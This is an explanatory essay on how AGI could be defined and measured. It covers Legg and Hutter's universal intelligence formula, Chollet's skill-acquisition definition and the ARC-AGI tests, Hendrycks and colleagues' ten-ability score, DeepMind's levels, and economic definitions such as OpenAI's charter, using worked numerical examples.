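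The philosopher P. D. Magnus objects to the question for a different reason. *Turing cycles* (2026) responds to the claim in Nature that current AI has general intelligence. It calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", which are related but don't form a single thing. On this view, AI has human-level intelligence in one sense but not in another. This goes further than saying that the word is vague. The thousand systems could at least be ranked, but if Magnus is right, two real systems may have different abilities from the grab bag, with no fact about which is closer to human-level intelligence.

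Toner would replace "AGI" with specific milestones, such as AI that fully automates AI research, is as adaptable as people, or could keep itself running without them. These are more informative, and they let people who worry about job losses use a different term from people who worry about machines escaping human control. But "as adaptable as people" doesn't specify which people or how to measure adaptability. Dropping "AGI" would separate questions that the word combines, though each would still need an exact criterion.

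There is also a case for keeping the term "AGI". Toner herself points out that "love" and "justice" are useful although they are fuzzy, and people still use "democracy" although they dispute its meaning. "AGI" still works as the name of a topic, much as "health" does, even where it works badly as a verdict. It also appears in decades of research, and in surveys and policies that people will go on citing. Even if researchers now use another term, readers comparing an old forecast with a new one have to know what "AGI" meant in each.

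Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), says that definitions help us identify important concepts, and he doesn't mind if people call Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI. But he also considers a definition that requires people to prefer hiring an AI over a human for almost any job, and says that AI has clearly not met it. Readers can disagree with either claim and still understand what he means.

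American labor statisticians treat "unemployment" similarly. They publish six measures, and the broadest includes people who work part time because they cannot find full-time work. Economists can argue about which measure best reflects hardship without abandoning the word "unemployment", as long as they say which measure they are using.

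## Definitions by learning and success across environments

One definition of intelligence measures how well a system does across many environments, and another measures how efficiently it learns. Neither uses a list of human feats, such as playing chess or passing the bar exam, so nobody can raise the threshold by removing feats that machines have mastered.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed experts' informal definitions of intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of this phrase mathematically.

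In Legg and Hutter's setup, an environment sends an agent an observation and a numerical reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. The setup uses rewards instead of instructions because a machine may not understand language, much as trainers use food to show an animal what they want. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one will be right half the time. A better agent would keep track of the results in case the coins are biased.

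An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every environment, multiplied by a weight for that environment and added up:

> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), over all environments μ in E

- **π** is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
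- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen general-purpose computer, the reference machine.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with every additional bit of complexity.
- **Σ** means adding up the results, and **Υ** is the total.

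The weights have to be unequal because equal weights across infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula produces the same four numbers followed by 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports a definition based on success in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

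Suppose there are only three environments and two agents. One agent is a learner that picks up simple patterns, and the other is a chess program. (Real environments would need much longer programs than these.)

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same button always pays | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A button pays if the agent pressed the other one last | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
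| Chess | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The learner scores 0.9/2 + 0.6/4 + 0.1/8 = 0.6125, and the chess program scores 0.2/2 + 0.2/4 + 1/8 = 0.275. The learner is more intelligent by this measure, although it plays chess very badly.

Legg and Hutter reach the same verdict on Deep Blue. Chess has a small weight in their formula because it is complex, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They conclude that a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions brought rewards would score higher. The weight of chess is the same whether or not a machine can play it, so this verdict is not an example of the AI effect.

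### No exact score, no threshold and no agreed machine

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence, because no program can find the complexity of every environment. Legg and Hutter call their formula a definition, not a test, and compare it with the definition of randomness. An infinite sequence is random if it has no regularity that would allow a shorter description. Mathematicians can test a sequence for many patterns but never for all of them. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed. Legg and Hutter therefore prefer to keep the definition and look for better tests. One could estimate an agent's score by trying it in a large sample of randomly generated environments, and Legg and Veness worked on a practical version of this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

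The formula also has no threshold at which an agent becomes AGI. The human score would be an obvious choice, but Legg and Hutter did not know what it was. They thought it might not be much higher than the scores of some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialized for processing information from the human senses. If so, a machine could reach the human score without being able to do what most people expect of AGI.

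The ranking of agents also depends on the reference machine. A program describing chess could be very short on a computer that has chess as a built-in command. In the next table, the two agents' rewards stay the same and only the weights change.

| Reference machine | Weight of same button | Weight of other button | Weight of chess | Learner's score | Chess program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
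| First | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.6125 | 0.275 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Third | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.3125 | 0.575 |

On the third machine, the chess program is the more intelligent agent. Changing the reference machine can change an environment's complexity by only a limited number of bits, because one machine can run a program that imitates the other. A few bits hardly matter to the complexity of an environment whose shortest program is very long, but each bit doubles or halves the environment's weight, so making chess two bits less complex quadruples its weight.

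In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how extreme this effect can be. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to get the highest possible score, but that no computer could run. They imagined an environment in which the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where it always gets the full reward, or to "hell", where it never gets any. A reference machine can give this environment 99.9 percent of the weight and leave 0.1 percent for all the others. An agent that starts with the right action then scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001, including AIXI if its first action leads to hell. On another reference machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

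They chose these machines to produce absurd results, and they call them unnatural. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between *simple* reference machines would barely change the ranking of highly intelligent agents, and the 2015 proofs do not refute that. But researchers have not found a neutral way to exclude the unnatural machines. A 2010 attempt to identify the machines that others can imitate most easily failed because the calculation has no solution. People could instead accept only machines that are easy to imitate on some standard machine, but they would then have to choose the standard.

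Legg and Hutter's formula is therefore exact only once people agree on a reference machine. To answer "Has AGI arrived?" with it, they would also have to agree on what score counts as AGI and how to estimate a system's score.

### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can reach any level of skill at a given task by using unlimited training data or building in enough knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. His measure accounts for the system's priors (what it knows at the start), its experience (how much it practices), and how far the test situations differ from those it practiced on.

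Suppose two systems start out knowing only the rules of a new board game. After training, each wins 60 percent of its games against the same opponent. System A practiced for 50 games and System B for 5 million. A test of skill would rate them equal, though A is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense because it needed much less practice. But if A turned out to contain a library of expert games, the comparison would be unfair because A had more prior knowledge.

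Chollet distinguishes between a learning system and the "skill program" it produces for a task. For example, a training algorithm might produce a network that plays one video game. Playing the game tests the network's skill, but intelligence in Chollet's sense is a property of the training algorithm.

Chollet uses this distinction to answer the charge that people redefine intelligence whenever machines succeed. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it. A chess program's skill may come from its programmers' intelligence instead. He concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task itself is to acquire new skills across a broad range. He published this in 2019, before language models passed bar exams, so people who dismiss such results for his reasons are using an argument that predates them.

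Chollet's definition does not capture everything people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the ordinary notion reduces to it. A judge who learned the law slowly but now decides hard cases well would strike most people as intelligent. Chollet says he is not offering the "one true" definition. He also accepts that skill is the right measure when people want a system only for a particular task. A company that needs its invoices processed, for example, has little reason to care how many the system saw in training.

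The 2019 definition also sets no threshold for AGI, leaving people to decide which tasks matter and how much skill is enough. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, later supplied a threshold in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this standard, a system that learned as well as people do would be AGI even if it knew almost nothing to begin with, and knowing more than any person would not make up for learning new things poorly.

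### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet released a test made up of puzzles with his definition. To compare people and machines fairly, he tried to design puzzles that require only knowledge people have from birth or very early in life, such as basic counting, basic geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. The puzzles contain no words, so knowing a language does not help.

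Each puzzle in the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of colored grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns one grid into the other. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The examples are the experience, and the rule is the new skill. Every puzzle has a different rule, and ARC Prize keeps the official test puzzles private so that nobody can memorize the answers.

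| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Find the rule behind a few pairs of grids | The same, with several steps or interacting rules | Play an unfamiliar game without instructions |
| Time people need | About 30 seconds per puzzle | About 5 minutes per puzzle | A few minutes for most games, 20 at most |
| What counts | Correct grids | Correct grids | Levels completed and number of actions |

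In ARC-AGI-3, players see a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells them what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier. *Schema* (2026) describes the scoring, which compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need the first time they play. Later levels count for more. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a system that takes twice as many actions as people on a level gets a quarter of the credit.

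Machines did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. The winners of a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of handwritten rules. In 2024, models that kept training during the test raised the best competition score to 53.5 percent. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, then made further progress. *PotARCin* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated, meaning scores are close to the maximum.

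ARC-AGI-2 stayed difficult for a much shorter time. The best entry in the 2025 competition, a small model, solved 24 percent of the private puzzles. But *ARC-AGI-3* reports strong progress by the leading commercial models that same year, and ARC Prize released a third version twelve months after the second. People could solve every game in it, while the best AI systems at first scored below 1 percent. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on its harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

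High scores on the first two versions of ARC may exaggerate how well the models learn. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful solutions, perhaps millions of times. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with the leading models, whether or not their developers intended it. When it gave Google's Gemini 3 grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colors, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colors ARC uses for those numbers. This suggests the model had seen a lot of ARC material, but it does not show how much of the score came from practice.

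The third version makes such practice harder because the private games differ more from the public ones. It still measures only part of what Chollet meant by efficiency, since it counts the actions a system takes in a game but not the computation between them or the training beforehand. A system could therefore match people's number of actions after far more practice on other games than they had. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on earlier ARC tests differed in computational efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

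### Moving threshold or better measurement

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version of the benchmark should be "easy for humans, hard for AI", and calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target". ARC Prize keeps making new versions as machines master the old ones, which looks like the AI effect.

However, the case for better measurement is strong. The tests have changed since 2019, but the idea behind them, learning new skills as efficiently as people do, has stayed much the same. Chollet warned from the beginning that a system could gain skill through training alone, and the Gemini result is some evidence that this happened. Ordinary people do well on every version, so ARC Prize does not demand more of machines than of people.

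ARC Prize has also said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Someone who always moved the threshold above the best machine could not accept that condition. Passing one version of ARC Prize's test is not enough to meet the condition. ARC Prize says that a system beats ARC-AGI-3 if it needs no more actions than people, on average, in private games it has not seen before. But it cautions that even a near-perfect score on that test would not prove AGI, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes.

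A single task that most people find easy and the best AI systems fail is enough to show that the stopping condition has not been met. A conclusion that it has been met is less secure, because someone may think of such a task later, but ARC Prize could fix this by limiting the search in advance. For example, it could give 50 designers six months to find a task that nine out of ten untrained adults can do in 20 minutes and that the best system fails more than half the time. If they found none, the answer would be yes, even if someone discovered such a task later.

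Low scores on each new version of the test are also a poor measure of how far machines are from AGI. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of task that people find easy, and a system can do all but 50 of them. If designers draw a new test from those 50, the system will score zero even though it can do 99.5 percent of the tasks. The designers would be right that a gap remains, but they couldn't tell its size from the score.

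Meeting the condition would not satisfy everyone either, because success at tasks that people find easy would not show that a machine could discover a drug or run a company. The ARC tests are narrower still. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that they may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. Someone who accepts Chollet's definition can share this worry, since ARC-AGI is only an indicator of efficient learning.

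### What the "relativity" theorems prove

*The Relativity of AGI* argues that every definition of AGI must choose which tasks to count. It treats AGI as a relation between a system and four things: a set of tasks, a distribution of how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. A system must also meet nine requirements, including breadth, learning, transfer of skills between tasks, and reliable estimates of its own chances of success.

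The main theorem is that the same system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof is that if a system does well at one task and badly at another, an examiner can choose a distribution that contains only the first task or only the second. Legg and Hutter's weights have the same problem. Their formula covers all computable environments, but how much each one counts depends on the choice of reference machine.

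Another theorem concerns systems that stop qualifying after a small change in their tasks. Suppose the definition allows a system to fail at 5 percent of its tasks, and it currently fails at 4 percent of those in an office. If the office replaced slightly more than 1 percent of the work with tasks the system cannot do, the system would no longer qualify. The preprint claims that "arbitrarily small" changes can have this effect, but its proof requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate. A system that never failed before would still qualify until tasks it could not do made up more than 5 percent of its work. Only a system already at the limit can lose its status through an arbitrarily small change.

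The preprint also claims that a system is not robust if some disturbance, such as rewording the tasks, makes it noticeably worse at any share of them. Its proof works only if the definition allows no failures. If rewording makes the system worse at 1 percent of the tasks and the definition tolerates failure on 5 percent, the system still counts as robust.

One claim is that no computer program can certify AGI, and that a system therefore cannot certify itself. This claim relies on Rice's theorem of 1953, which applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. According to the theorem, no single program can examine the code of every program and always correctly determine whether it has that property.

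Rice's theorem applies to programs in general, including ones that may run forever. The systems in the preprint have limited time and memory, so an examiner can run one on a task until its time is up and see whether it succeeded. If the list of tasks is finite, the examiner could in principle test the system on every task. The preprint would need a further argument to show that AGI is undecidable for such systems.

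Even if the theorem did apply, it would rule out only a certifier that is right about every possible system, not a correct verdict about one of them. No program can tell for every program whether it will stop, but anyone can see that a program that prints "hello" and then ends will stop. Similarly, a system might correctly establish that it is AGI without being able to judge all the others. The preprint concludes that AI systems cannot improve themselves by a process that depends on certifying their own generality, but a system that redesigned itself would need to check only the new version, and good evidence might be enough.

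A formally undecidable problem also differs from a question that people cannot answer because its terms are unclear. Each case of an undecidable problem has a definite answer, but no single method can find all the answers. Mathematicians need an exact definition of the problem before they can prove this, and "Has AGI arrived?" usually lacks one. A perfect certifier would not help two people who disagree about whether AGI includes physical work, because they would give it different definitions.

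Once people agree on a definition, evidence short of proof is often enough. Suppose they accept a distribution of tasks and a maximum failure rate of 5 percent. If a system fails 20 of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from that distribution, its true failure rate is very probably below about 3 percent, so they can reasonably conclude that it meets the requirement. They might be wrong, as they might be about a drug's safety after a clinical trial, but Rice's theorem is no reason to withhold a verdict.

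## Definitions by comparison with people: abilities and jobs

People who call a machine "human-level" more often mean that it can do what humans can do, either on tests of mental ability or at work, than that it learns new skills as efficiently as people do. They have to decide which humans and which tasks they mean, what tools each side may use, how reliable the machine must be, and whether its cost matters. Published definitions usually leave some of this open. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that the definitions used by Microsoft, OpenAI and Google all allow a comparison with the best person at each task, a random person, or an average of all humanity.

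Suppose 1,000 adults each draft a contract, and 20 of them are lawyers. A machine writes a better draft than all 980 non-lawyers and 10 of the lawyers. It has beaten 99 percent of the adults but only half of the lawyers, so one newspaper could report that it drafts contracts far better than people do, and another that it is an average lawyer.

Tools also affect the comparison. If a machine can look up the answers to history questions online and a person must answer without a phone, the test compares the machine's ability to search with the person's memory. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, would test an AI system together with its built-in tools and let the human participants use the same ones. They admit that a model's measured intelligence would then depend on its harness (the software and tools around it), which is like saying that a calculator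 makes a person more intelligent.

A machine can also do well at each step of a job but fail too often at the whole job. If it has a 95 percent chance of getting each of 20 steps right, and nobody corrects its mistakes, it will finish without an error only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). A person who gets each step right 99 percent of the time will do so 82 percent of the time. A machine that did an accountant's work perfectly for $1,000 an hour would be human-level by most ability tests, but few firms would pay that much to use it.

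### The slide toward superintelligence

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) separates three things that people call AGI. Weak AGI performs tasks at the level of an average human. Partial AGI performs most tasks at the level of a human expert, with limited autonomy. Full AGI performs roughly all human intellectual tasks on its own, at or beyond expert level.

People can slide from the weak sense to the full one by steps that each look reasonable. A machine that did arithmetic like an average adult would impress nobody, so they compare it with the best human calculator. They do the same with chess once machines play well, then with translation and programming. After they do this for every field, the machine has to match the best mathematician, the best novelist and the best lawyer at once, which no human has ever done.

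Even the median is a stricter standard than it sounds if a machine has to reach it in every ability. Suppose there are ten abilities and they are statistically independent. Half of all people are above the median in any one ability, but only one in 1,024 is above it in all ten. Only one in ten billion would be in the top tenth for all ten, and fewer than ten billion people are alive. Human abilities do correlate, so the real proportions are higher, but a machine at the median in every ability would still be more versatile than most people.

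*From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as one that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. Since current models are already superhuman in many respects, the first AGI by this definition would be too. Its abilities would therefore be very unlike an average person's, and people may be tempted to call it superintelligent, or to deny that it is AGI because it is still ordinary at something. To prevent both mistakes, a definition has to specify which people the system is compared with, and that comparison has to stay the same.

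### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They mean the abilities one such person often has, and they explicitly reject comparison with the combined knowledge of all educated people. Marcus is among the paper's 33 authors.

Hendrycks and colleagues make the definition measurable by using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence. Psychologists developed this model over more than a century by giving people many tests and using statistics to find which scores rise and fall together. It has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of the broad abilities for machines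 and gave each a weight of 10 percent. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that they left out six physical or sensory domains. The next table gives each AI model's points out of 10.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
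| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
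| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

AGI requires 100 percent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but neither model could reliably store anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia. People often work around it by giving a model all the relevant documents each time, so that its working memory makes up for the missing long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of generality.

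Burnell and colleagues would judge some of these workarounds differently, because they want to measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. They could give a system credit for memory if it used a built-in searchable notebook to remember a customer's preferences for a year. Hendrycks and colleagues might still give the same system a low score, because they say that looking things up in a database is no substitute for an integrated memory that learns from experience.

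### One score from ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can be misleading. A system could score 90 percent overall but zero on long-term memory storage, which would severely limit what it could do. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores. The next table combines the scores of three invented systems in three ways. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores.

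| System | Memory storage | Each of the other nine | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 100 | 91 | 79 | 10 |

The arithmetic mean gives A and B the same score, although B forgets everything. It also puts C slightly ahead of A, while the geometric mean puts A well ahead. The minimum is the strictest because it counts only the worst score, so it would not rise if A improved at nine of its ten abilities.

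Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that strengths should not make up for severe weaknesses, because human abilities depend on each other and the weakest part often limits a complex system. He uses scores for GPT-5 that average 58 percent, one point more than in the table of domains, and calculates a geometric mean of 16 percent. The geometric mean would be zero, because GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, but Fourati replaced that zero with one millionth. Using one trillionth instead would have given about 4 percent. GPT-5 scores 24 percent on his preferred measure, which averages over a range of means from lenient to strict.

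Fourati supports this figure by noting that it is close to GPT-5's scores of 10 to 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average score across ten abilities are on different scales and can be close by coincidence.

If AGI requires a score of 100 percent, the choice of mean does not affect whether a system meets the definition, because the system needs full marks in every domain and all three methods then give 100. The weights do not affect this either, as long as each is above zero, but they do affect how close a system seems to be. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 74 if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together counted for 60 percent, and about 46 if they counted for only 10 percent.

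However, 100 percent is a higher standard than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything they test, not just someone with a college degree. If most graduates would score, say, 85, a critic could reasonably ask why a machine needs 100 to match them. But with a threshold of 85, System B would pass by the arithmetic mean and fail by the other two, so people would have to agree on how to combine the scores before they could say whether AGI has arrived.

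Tests designed for people cause another difficulty because, Ernest Davis writes, their designers assume that everyone who takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence. The psychologists who developed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model identified its broad abilities from how people's scores vary, and a machine's abilities might divide differently. This is a good reason to doubt that the ten scores explain how a machine works. It is a weaker objection to using them as a list of things an educated person can do, since a machine that cannot recall yesterday's conversation lacks something useful however its mind is structured.

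The definition meets the four conditions for an answerable question fairly well. It is exact enough to give a clear no for GPT-5, and people can collect the evidence by trying the tasks. The list of abilities is fixed, although examiners may use newer tests as they become available. The definition is weakest on who applies it, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to grade systems and publish their own estimates, which others can then check for reasonableness. Two graders could easily disagree about a system close to 100.

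### DeepMind's levels and profiles

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, set out Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI. They wanted to describe a path to AGI instead of a single endpoint, so they made a grid with performance on one side and generality on the other. A system is either narrow or general, and its level depends on how well it does most of its tasks:

1. Emerging: as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
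2. Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
3. Expert: at the 90th percentile of skilled adults or higher.
4. Exceptional: at the 99th percentile or higher.
5. Superhuman: better than everyone.

Level 0 is for things that are not AI, such as calculator software. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best Go players, is an exceptional narrow system. The leading chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays competently but were still at the Emerging level for most tasks, so Morris and colleagues placed them in the lowest general category, Emerging AGI.

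Levels 2 and up compare a machine with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared only with that of people fluent and literate in English. In the contract example, the machine would be at the 50th percentile, not the 99th. A system could be only Competent in this sense and still do better than most adults at nearly every specialized task, because most adults have never learned it.

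Morris and colleagues place rival definitions at different levels of the grid: level 1 for Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 claim that AGI had already arrived, level 2 for Legg's definition and level 4 for OpenAI's charter. They consider Competent AGI the best match for many earlier definitions, which is a reasonable choice, but the grid itself doesn't determine which level should count as AGI.

"Most" tasks is also vague. System B scores zero for memory storage but is excellent in the other nine domains, so it would seem to be far above Competent. Morris and colleagues also treat the ability to learn new tasks as a key requirement for generality, which B might fail, but they do not say how badly a system can do at learning before it stops counting as general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that generality is a matter of degree. They proposed five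 degrees in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). At the fourth, an agent can operate in the majority of the domains in which people do cognitive tasks. Using degrees replaces one dividing line with several, and each needs its own exact criterion.

Legg and Morris also worked on the framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026. It compares AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, rather than with skilled adults. It divides intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Speed is not included because it depends partly on hardware. GPT-5's poor result for speed, which counts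 against it under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, would therefore not count against it here.

For each faculty, examiners would report what percentage of the human sample a system outperforms, without averaging the results across faculties. Burnell and colleagues say a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence, so their framework can be used to show that AGI has not arrived. They do not say which profile would show that it has. They describe one hypothetical system above the median in all ten faculties and another at the 99th percentile in all ten, and even for the second they want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions.

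Burnell and colleagues choose a better judge, because they want an independent third party to audit both the tests and the results. But many of the tests did not exist when they published the framework, and they found large gaps for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In the announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited the public to help fill such gaps through a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions.

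*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on *many* cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that the claim holds only if AGI means good performance on some range of tasks, and that the claim fails by the standards of Hendrycks and colleagues, DeepMind's levels and Chollet. The claim uses the same comparator as Hendrycks and colleagues, but the word "many" lets people who make it leave out every task the systems fail.

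### The employment test and OpenAI's charter

Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict automation. People who care most about automation usually define AGI by work instead. According to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested an "employment test" of whether machines can do people's jobs. He thought machines with true human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things people do. MIRI considered his test even more demanding than Goertzel's, in which a robot has to enroll at a university, attend classes like any other student and earn a degree.

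In a set of lecture slides, Nilsson presented the employment test alongside the Turing test as a way to tell whether computers are intelligent. His list of jobs includes convention planner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. A machine without a body could not do the last two, however well it reasoned.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This excludes systems that need constant supervision. It also excludes systems that only equal human workers, which Sarma and colleagues would count as AGI because they require work "at or above human level". The charter's definition does not count work that nobody pays for. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have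 no clear economic value.

OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also uses the looser description "generally smarter than humans", which does not refer to work or autonomy. A system that did better than people on every reasoning test but could not do a week's work unsupervised might meet this description but not the charter's.

### What counts as most work

"Most" work could mean most tasks, jobs, hours or wages. Suppose a small economy has 100 workers in four occupations. Each occupation has ten tasks of its own, and everyone works the same number of hours, divided equally among the ten. A machine outperforms people at some of the tasks.

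| Occupation | Workers | Hourly wage | Tasks the machine does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 10 | $90 | 10 of 10 |
| Accountant | 20 | $60 | 8 of 10 |
| Receptionist | 20 | $20 | 7 of 10 |
| Cleaner | 50 | $20 | 0 of 10 |

The machine is better at 25 of the 40 tasks. These tasks occupy the equivalent of 40 full-time workers and account for $2,140 of the $3,500 that all the workers earn in an hour. But programming is the only job the machine can do from start to finish. The next table gives its share of the work by each measure, both for the whole economy and without the cleaners, since some people exclude physical work.

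| Measure of work | All work | Office work only |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 63% | 83% |
| Jobs the machine can do completely | 10% | 20% |
| Hours | 40% | 80% |
| Wages | 61% | 86% |

If "most" means more than half, the machine is AGI by tasks and wages but not by jobs or hours. If physical work is excluded, it also qualifies by hours. OpenAI's charter does not specify whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues suggest that OpenAI did not have it in mind, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

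Fletcher and Khan describe a more exact rule proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI, and says it will have arrived when AI passes the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. In the example, the machine could pass only as a programmer, and programmers earn 26 percent of all wages. By Mann's rule, transformative AI has therefore not arrived, even though the machine can do tasks worth 61 percent of wages. The rule does not count part of a job, such as eight tenths of an accountant's work.

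The answer can also change because automation changes the work. Suppose firms let the machine do everything it does better, and competition cuts the price of those tasks by 90 percent. Their value falls from $2,140 to $214, while the remaining tasks are still worth $1,360. The machine's share of the value drops from 61 to 14 percent, although its abilities have not changed. If people count only the work that humans are still paid to do, its share is zero. A definition that measures the work again after automation has the same defect as a list of abilities from which people delete whatever machines have mastered.

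Fixing the list of work at a particular date avoids this problem. For example, people could use the jobs and wages of 2018, the year of the charter. The list would miss new kinds of work, and someone might fairly object that people would learn little from it about the economy of 2040. But people could add a second question with a newer list and keep the answer to the first.

In surveys of AI researchers, the definition of high-level machine intelligence requires unaided machines to do *every* task, not just most, better and more cheaply than human workers. Counting tasks, hours or wages then gives the same answer, because all of them have to reach 100 percent. One exception is enough for a no, so the machine in the example would fail even if it learned 14 of the 15 tasks it still lacks. A yes is much harder to establish, since nobody can test a machine on every task. The exact wording also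 didn't produce stable forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that framing the question differently can shift estimates under one definition by 10 to 15 years.

### Able to do the work, or actually doing it

The charter's word "outperform" could mean that AI systems *can* do most work better than people, or that they are already doing it. Morris and colleagues argue that any definition of AGI should require only the ability. A country might ban AI from practicing law, or patients might insist on seeing a human doctor, but neither would make the systems less capable. If AGI required deployment, passing or repealing a law could change whether it had arrived, even if the systems stayed the same.

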